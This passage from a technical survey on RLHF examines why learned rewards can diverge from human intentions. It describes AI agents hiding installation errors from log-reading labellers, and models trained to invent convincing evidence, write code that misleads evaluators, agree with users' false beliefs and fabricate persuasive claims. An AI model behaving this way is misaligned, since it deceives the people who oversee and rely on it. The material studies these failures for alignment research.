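The constants depend heavily on $\beta$. For a user who values one response at 1 and the other at 0, bringing the bias below 0.01 takes about 10 votes at $\beta = 1$ but about 200 at $\beta = 4.6$. The votes must also be independent, which is unlikely when one person answers the same question 200 times. Chatbot Arena's dataset of January 2024 averaged fewer than three votes per user across all questions. Whitfill and Slocum's payment questions don't need this repetition, but they require an assumption about the value of a dollar.

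## From stated preferences to human intentions

In the guarantees for reward models and DPO, $r^*$ is the reward function that explains people's comparisons. A perfect estimate of $r^*$ would show how labellers choose under the conditions in which they label. Their intentions may differ from those choices, and collecting more comparisons under the same conditions will not remove the difference.

### What a label can express

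Suppose a man asks a chatbot for a diet to lose five kilograms before his sister's wedding in two weeks. The chatbot offers two diets, and he picks one after a quick look. At least five things could count as what he wants.

| | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Momentary choice | what he picks on the spot | the diet with the neat table of meals |
| Informed preference | what he would pick if he knew the relevant facts | the other diet, because the first would make him faint |
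| Instruction | what he asked for | any diet that takes off five kilograms in two weeks |
| Intention | what he is trying to achieve | fitting into his suit, which a tailor could let out by Friday |
| Interests | what is good for him, whether or not he agrees | no diet at all, because he is recovering from an eating disorder |

A comparison records only the momentary choice. For many requests this does no harm, since someone who asks for the capital of Peru wants "Lima" in every sense. When the five come apart, a guarantee about $r^*$ covers only part of the shortfall. Let $u$ be a reward function that expresses people's intentions, assuming one exists, $J_u(\pi)$ a policy's expected value under $u$, and $\pi_u$ the best policy for $u$. Then

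$$J_u(\pi_u) - J_u(\hat\pi) = \big[J_u(\pi_u) - J(\pi_u)\big] + \big[J(\pi_u) - J(\hat\pi)\big] + \big[J(\hat\pi) - J_u(\hat\pi)\big].$$

The theorems bound the middle bracket, which is at most the suboptimality under $r^*$. The outer brackets measure the labellers' errors. If labellers overrate fabricated citations by 1 point, and 30% of the trained model's responses contain one, the last bracket is 0.3 however many comparisons the labellers make.

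### Labellers who see only part of what happened

One source of these errors is missing information. Someone who rates an AI agent's work may see a summary or a log but not every action behind it. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) model a labeller who forms a belief about what happened from what is visible, then compares the expected returns under that belief. They keep the logistic link, so the labeller's only fault is a lack of information. If each course of events always produces the same observations, standard RLHF with unlimited comparisons recovers the apparent return, which is the return the labeller expects after seeing those observations. The best policy for the learned reward is then the one with the highest average apparent return.

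In one of their examples, an agent installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, a package for computing on graphics cards. The labeller sees only a log. The drivers are worth 1, a working CUDA adds another 10, and a failed CUDA installation subtracts 5. The agent can also suppress error messages so that a failure leaves no trace in the log, and a hidden failure subtracts 6. A log that mentions only the drivers can mean that the agent stopped there or that it tried CUDA, failed and hid the error.

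Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time, and the labeller thinks there is a 50% chance that a silent log conceals a failure. The labeller values a silent log at $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times (-5) = -2$ and a logged failure at $1 - 5 = -4$, so hiding a failure makes it look better by 2. The table compares this case with one in which CUDA installs 10% of the time and the labeller thinks there is a 90% chance that a silent log conceals a failure.

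| What the agent does after installing the drivers | True return, 50% case | Apparent return, 50% case | True return, 10% case | Apparent return, 10% case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| installs CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| installs CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the 50% case, the agent should install CUDA and log errors, but RLHF trains it to hide them. This would happen even if the labeller suspected a cover-up 80% of the time, since hiding errors looks better at any suspicion below 5/6. In the 10% case, the agent should stop, but a suspicious labeller undervalues the resulting silent log. RLHF therefore trains the agent to attempt an installation that will probably fail, because the attempt will at least produce a complete log.

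Lang and colleagues define a failure for each case. Let $\bar E^+$ be the average amount by which labellers overestimate a policy's return, counting underestimates as zero, and let $\bar E^-$ be the average underestimate. Compared with the best policy, a policy shows

- deceptive inflation if its $\bar E^+$ and its apparent return are both higher;
- overjustification if its $\bar E^-$ and its true return are both lower.

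In the 50% case, hiding errors raises $\bar E^+$ from 0 to 1.5. In the 10% case, attempting the installation lowers $\bar E^-$ from 5.4 to 0, but also lowers the true return by 3.5.

Their Theorem 4.5 shows that deceptive inflation and overjustification are the only ways to fail in this setting. Suppose the policy that looks best is not truly best, and the truly best policy does not look best. Moving from the truly best policy to the one that looks best raises the apparent return and lowers the true return, so the gap between the two returns grows. This gap equals $\bar E^+ - \bar E^-$, so it can grow only if $\bar E^+$ rises (deceptive inflation) or $\bar E^-$ falls (overjustification). The theorem also applies to DPO and does not assume that the agent intends to deceive.

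### When the true return is still recoverable

A developer who knows exactly what labellers believe on seeing each log can use those beliefs to fit a return function to their choices. Whether this recovers the true return depends on how much the logs leave out. The map $\mathbf{B}$ takes a return function to the returns that labellers expect on seeing each possible log. By Theorem 5.2, comparisons determine the true return up to a constant exactly when, among the return functions that a reward function can produce, $\mathbf{B}$ maps only the zero function to zero.

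The CUDA example fails this test. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so labellers' comparisons can reveal only the average value of success with and without suppression. If labellers think both equally likely, a reward of 10 for each fits their choices, but so does a reward of 20 for success with suppression and 0 for success without it. An agent trained on the second reward would hide errors even if the developer had modelled the labellers perfectly.

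A similar example passes. An agent installs the programming language Python and then, optionally, the library NumPy. A successful NumPy installation leaves nothing in the log, so a log that mentions only Python may mean that the agent stopped there or that NumPy installed successfully. From other, unambiguous logs, the developer can learn the value of a failed NumPy installation with and without Python. The difference is the value Python adds, so the developer can work out that stopping after Python is worth 1. If labellers value the ambiguous log at 3.5 and think both explanations equally likely, installing both successfully must be worth 6.

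When the test is passed, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred return. In four simulated settings, ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, while the version that modelled beliefs found it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those three successes to luck, because the comparisons had left the return ambiguous. They also acknowledge that real people don't hold beliefs about every detail of a complex environment, so a practical model would have to be limited to the features that matter for the reward.

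### Answers that persuade without being correct

Labellers can also overlook information they have been shown, especially when they are short of time. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF exploits this. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write short programs. For the stories, they used two reward models, one fitted to people's judgements of similar arguments and one to votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgements for the programs, so they rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests. Passing these tests correlated with people's verdicts almost as well as those verdicts correlated with each other.

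They then paid 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge outputs for 250 questions per task, produced before and after training. Readers had three minutes per question and could consult the story. Programmers had ten minutes and could run the code on their own test cases. Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings, but approval rose.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
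|---|---|---|---|
| stories, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| stories, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Lack of effort by the evaluators doesn't explain the change. Programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The trained story model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that passed the evaluators' own tests but failed the full test set.

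The cause is less clear. The released training code cut each story to 482 tokens, although the stories average about 5,000, and in 86–88% of cases the shortened text did not contain the answer. The reward models did not see the story. The model could therefore seldom learn to answer correctly, and its reward did not depend on being right. Other researchers used a newer language model and revised prompts, and gave both the language model and the reward model the full story. Training with the general reward model then raised accuracy above 70%. With the newer model and the shortened stories, accuracy stayed near chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The researchers did not repeat the human evaluation or retrain in the other two settings. About a third of the programming inputs were also cut short.

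One defence of the original design is that people in a hurry can't check a long article either. On that reading, the experiment is an extreme case of partial observation, in which the reward reflects only how an answer sounds. It shows that RLHF under such conditions can make wrong answers more convincing to real people, but it is poor evidence of how often this happens when the reward model has access to the facts.

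Later work finds a similar tension in other settings. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), more than 80% of responses earned the top satisfaction rating after RLHF, but empty rhetoric, misleading half-truths, weasel words and unverified claims became more common in a simulated marketplace. In two other papers, models were trained to persuade, which is not the aim of ordinary RLHF. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that where such training made models more persuasive, it tended to make them less accurate. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), a model was rewarded only for changing a listener's belief. Against stubborn listeners, its fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six after 100 training steps.

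### How a slight bias becomes a strong habit

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show how a bias in labels passes into behaviour, using the tendency to agree with a user's false belief. Divide the responses to a prompt into those that agree and those that correct. Under the best penalised policy, the odds of agreeing equal the reference policy's odds multiplied by

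$$\frac{\text{average of } e^{\hat r/\lambda} \text{ over agreeing responses}}{\text{average of } e^{\hat r/\lambda} \text{ over correcting responses}},$$

where both averages use the reference policy's probabilities. Suppose that the reference policy agrees 30% of the time and that 62% of labellers prefer any agreeing response to any correcting one. The Bradley–Terry reward gap is then 0.5. With $\lambda = 1$ the trained policy agrees 41% of the time, and with $\lambda = 0.25$ it agrees 76% of the time. No step in this process involves a fitting error, since the reward model reports the labellers' preferences exactly.

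The average reward can favour correction even when most labellers prefer agreement in most comparisons. If 60% of labellers prefer agreement to each of nine corrections, but 99% prefer a tenth correction to agreement, the average log-odds slightly favour correction, because the strong preference for the tenth outweighs the weak preferences against the other nine.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models score agreement with a user's error above correction. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each, and scored them with public reward models. Agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. On those prompts, choosing the highest-scoring of several responses increased agreement with the error, and on the rest it reduced it. The responses came from a model instructed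 to agree or to correct, so the difference in scores could differ for spontaneous answers.

They also derive the smallest change to the trained policy, measured by KL divergence, that stops agreement from rising above its original rate. This change is equivalent to subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward of every agreeing response. In the example above, the penalty is 0.5, the size of the labellers' bias. Applying the penalty requires a way to detect agreement and identify which users are mistaken, which the comparisons don't provide.

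### What people judge when they compare behaviour

Even a well-informed, unbiased labeller may be answering a question other than the one the algorithm assumes. Christiano and colleagues assume that people compare the total reward within each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people compare the quality of the decisions. If $V^*(s)$ is the most reward obtainable from state $s$ onwards, and each action always has the same result, the value that a clip throws away is

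$$V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \big[\text{reward in the clip} + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\big].$$

(They call this the clip's regret, which is separate from regret over rounds of learning.)

Suppose an agent in a maze receives a reward of −1 for every step until it gets out. Two clips each start five steps from the exit and last two steps. In the first, the agent walks towards the exit and ends three steps away. In the second, it walks in the other direction and ends seven steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the usual model predicts an even split in preferences. The agent wastes no reward in the first clip and 4 in the second, so the alternative model predicts that 98% of people prefer the first. The two models also treat luck differently. If a clip shows someone buying a winning lottery ticket, the usual model scores it highly because its total reward is high, while the alternative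 marks it down because buying the ticket was a poor decision.

Knox and colleagues collected people's preferences in a simulated grid world and found that the decision-quality model predicted them better and led to better policies. The model assumes that labellers can recognise the best course of action, which they are less likely to do in fields they don't know well. For a chatbot that gives only one response, the two models are equivalent because nothing happens after the response.

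*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when developers use the wrong preference model and read judgements of decisions as judgements of reward. In the maze, the fitted function would give 0 for a step towards the exit and −2 for a step away from it. An agent maximising this function would still take the shortest route out, but if the exit moved, the function would keep rewarding steps towards the old one. The true reward, −1 per step, would remain correct. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* tries to change how labellers judge instead of changing the model to suit them.

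A labeller's judgement of a decision also depends on what they expect the agent to do next. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) uses the motivating example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a long road inland. The cliff road is better if the car drives perfectly and worse if it drives clumsily. A labeller who overestimates the car's skill will prefer the cliff road, and training on that preference will then send a clumsy car along it.

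The theorem bounds how far the trained policy can fall short of the best one that any labelling of the same pairs could have produced. If the labeller misjudges the value of one action in one state by $\delta$, the shortfall is at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an error of 1 can lead to a shortfall of up to 10. The theorem assumes noiseless comparisons of single steps and a policy stored as a table that respects every preference.

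In a simulated grid world with cliffs, an agent whose moves were random half the time had an average return of −7.4 when the simulated labeller knew this and −8.5 when the labeller expected perfect control. At three of the four noise levels tested, the agent did best when the labeller knew the true noise level. At the fourth, with 10% random moves, it did better when the labeller expected perfect control (3.1 against 1.5).

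To test whether such beliefs affect real labels, Dandekar and colleagues showed some participants a video of a simulated car driving well and others a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, each showing a faster drive and a more cautious one. With 46 people in each group, those who had seen the crashes preferred caution more often than those who had seen good driving ($p = 0.015$). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from a third group that saw no video. The analysis also excluded many participants and used only answers given with extreme confidence. So beliefs about the agent can shift labels, but the study doesn't show that they distort ordinary labelling by much. The suggested remedy is to show labellers a representative sample of the current policy's behaviour before they judge it.

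### Labels made up on the spot

All these models assume that the labeller has a stable preference to report. Wu (2026) questions this in *Aligning to Illusions* with an experiment on choice blindness, which is people's failure to notice that someone has switched their choice. Fifty people picked the better of two AI responses and then explained why. On four trials each, the explanation page showed the rejected response as the one they had chosen. Participants did not report 91% of the 200 switches, and some praised details that appeared only in the rejected response.

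The experiment undermines the use of written explanations to check labels. It doesn't show that the original choices were arbitrary, because people made them before the switch. People may also trust a web page that tells them what they picked. AI judges have a different weakness. Most of the 15 language models tested detected a calm misstatement of their choice, but the typical model reversed its choice 91% of the time under explicit pressure to do so.

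The harm from unstable labels depends on where they occur. If 30% of labels flip at random, a 70% majority shrinks to 58%, so enough data still gives the right ranking. Flips concentrated on close comparisons can reverse that ranking. When Wu reversed the 30% of labels on which a reward model was least certain, the retrained model ranked 40% of pairs differently, compared with 23% when the reversed labels were the clearest cases. Accuracy on held-out comparisons may be a poor way to detect unstable labels, since it fell by only 0.9 percentage points when 10% of the training labels were reversed at random.

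### The objection that preferences are the wrong target

Some critics think that preferences are the wrong target, however carefully they are collected. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, often for the occasion, and that a ranking discards those reasons. Preferences also change over time and between contexts, so it is unclear which of them a system should satisfy, and some values may have no common measure. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning each system with normative standards suited to its social role, such as those of a good assistant, which the people affected would negotiate. In the diet example, a good assistant would mention the tailor and the risk of fainting whichever diet the man liked best. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) adds that current methods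 treat preferences as homogeneous and static.

The lack of a common measure between values can show up in comparisons. Someone torn between nursing and music may stay torn if the nursing salary rises slightly, even though the higher salary is plainly better. Suppose people split evenly between music and nursing at either salary, and 90% prefer nursing at the higher salary to nursing at the lower one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, 90% would also have to prefer the better-paid nursing job to music. The log-odds around this triangle sum to 2.2, slightly more than in the cycle with probabilities of 2/3. But limited attention could produce the same numbers, so they would not prove that the values are incommensurable.

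A natural reply is that comparisons can serve as evidence about what people want without defining it. Assistance games and the formalism of Jeon and colleagues both treat human choices this way. The reply also leaves room for role-based standards, because developers can ask labellers which response better meets a stated standard instead of which they like more. The theorems then apply unchanged, with $r^*$ measuring how well labellers judge each response to meet the standard.

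Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, rejects the reply. The same recorded choice may express an ethical commitment, a whim, conformity, a misunderstanding or an attempt to steer the model, and recording more choices can't settle which. Spizzirri argues that assuming people have a utility function and estimating it from data only moves the problem to the assumption, which is itself a judgement about values. This is right about choices on their own, but every use of evidence needs assumptions that the evidence doesn't supply, and some of those assumptions can be tested by other means. For example, a developer can check whether a labeller misunderstood by explaining the options and asking again.

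### What a guarantee about intentions would need

The reply depends on a link between intentions and labels that choices alone cannot establish. In the noisy-choice formula, $\sigma(\beta(u(y) - u(y')))$, reversing the signs of both $u$ and $\beta$ leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, so we cannot distinguish someone who usually chooses what they want from someone who wants the opposite and usually chooses wrongly. Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recount, that even a preference for simpler explanations does not rule out such absurd interpretations. A guarantee therefore needs an assumption from outside the comparisons.

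One possible way to infer intentions from stated preferences is to correctly model how people err. Suppose labellers overrate a confident tone by a fixed amount $b$. An experimenter could write each answer in both a confident and a tentative tone and have people compare the two versions. If 73% preferred the confident version, $b$ would be 1, and developers could subtract 1 from the reward of every confident response. This works only if tone has no value of its own and the bias is the same in every comparison. Each further kind of error needs its own measurement, and a guarantee covers only the errors included in the model.

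The other option is to use evidence that doesn't share the labellers' errors, such as program tests, complete logs or judgements from experts with no time limit. When Wen and colleagues trained models directly on correctness, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled evaluators far less often. Lang and colleagues suggest mixing a few expensive judgements based on full information with many cheap ones.

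Careful checks can also support a guarantee after training. If experts score 1,000 random responses from the finished policy between 0 and 1, the average score is within 0.043 of the policy's true average with 95% confidence. This assumes only that the experts judge what people intend and that the prompts resemble those in use, with no assumptions about the link function, coverage or realisability. The average estimates the policy's value but not how far it falls short of the best possible policy, and the sample can miss rare failures. Each new policy needs fresh checks. If developers train against the experts' scores, the average is no longer an independent measure.
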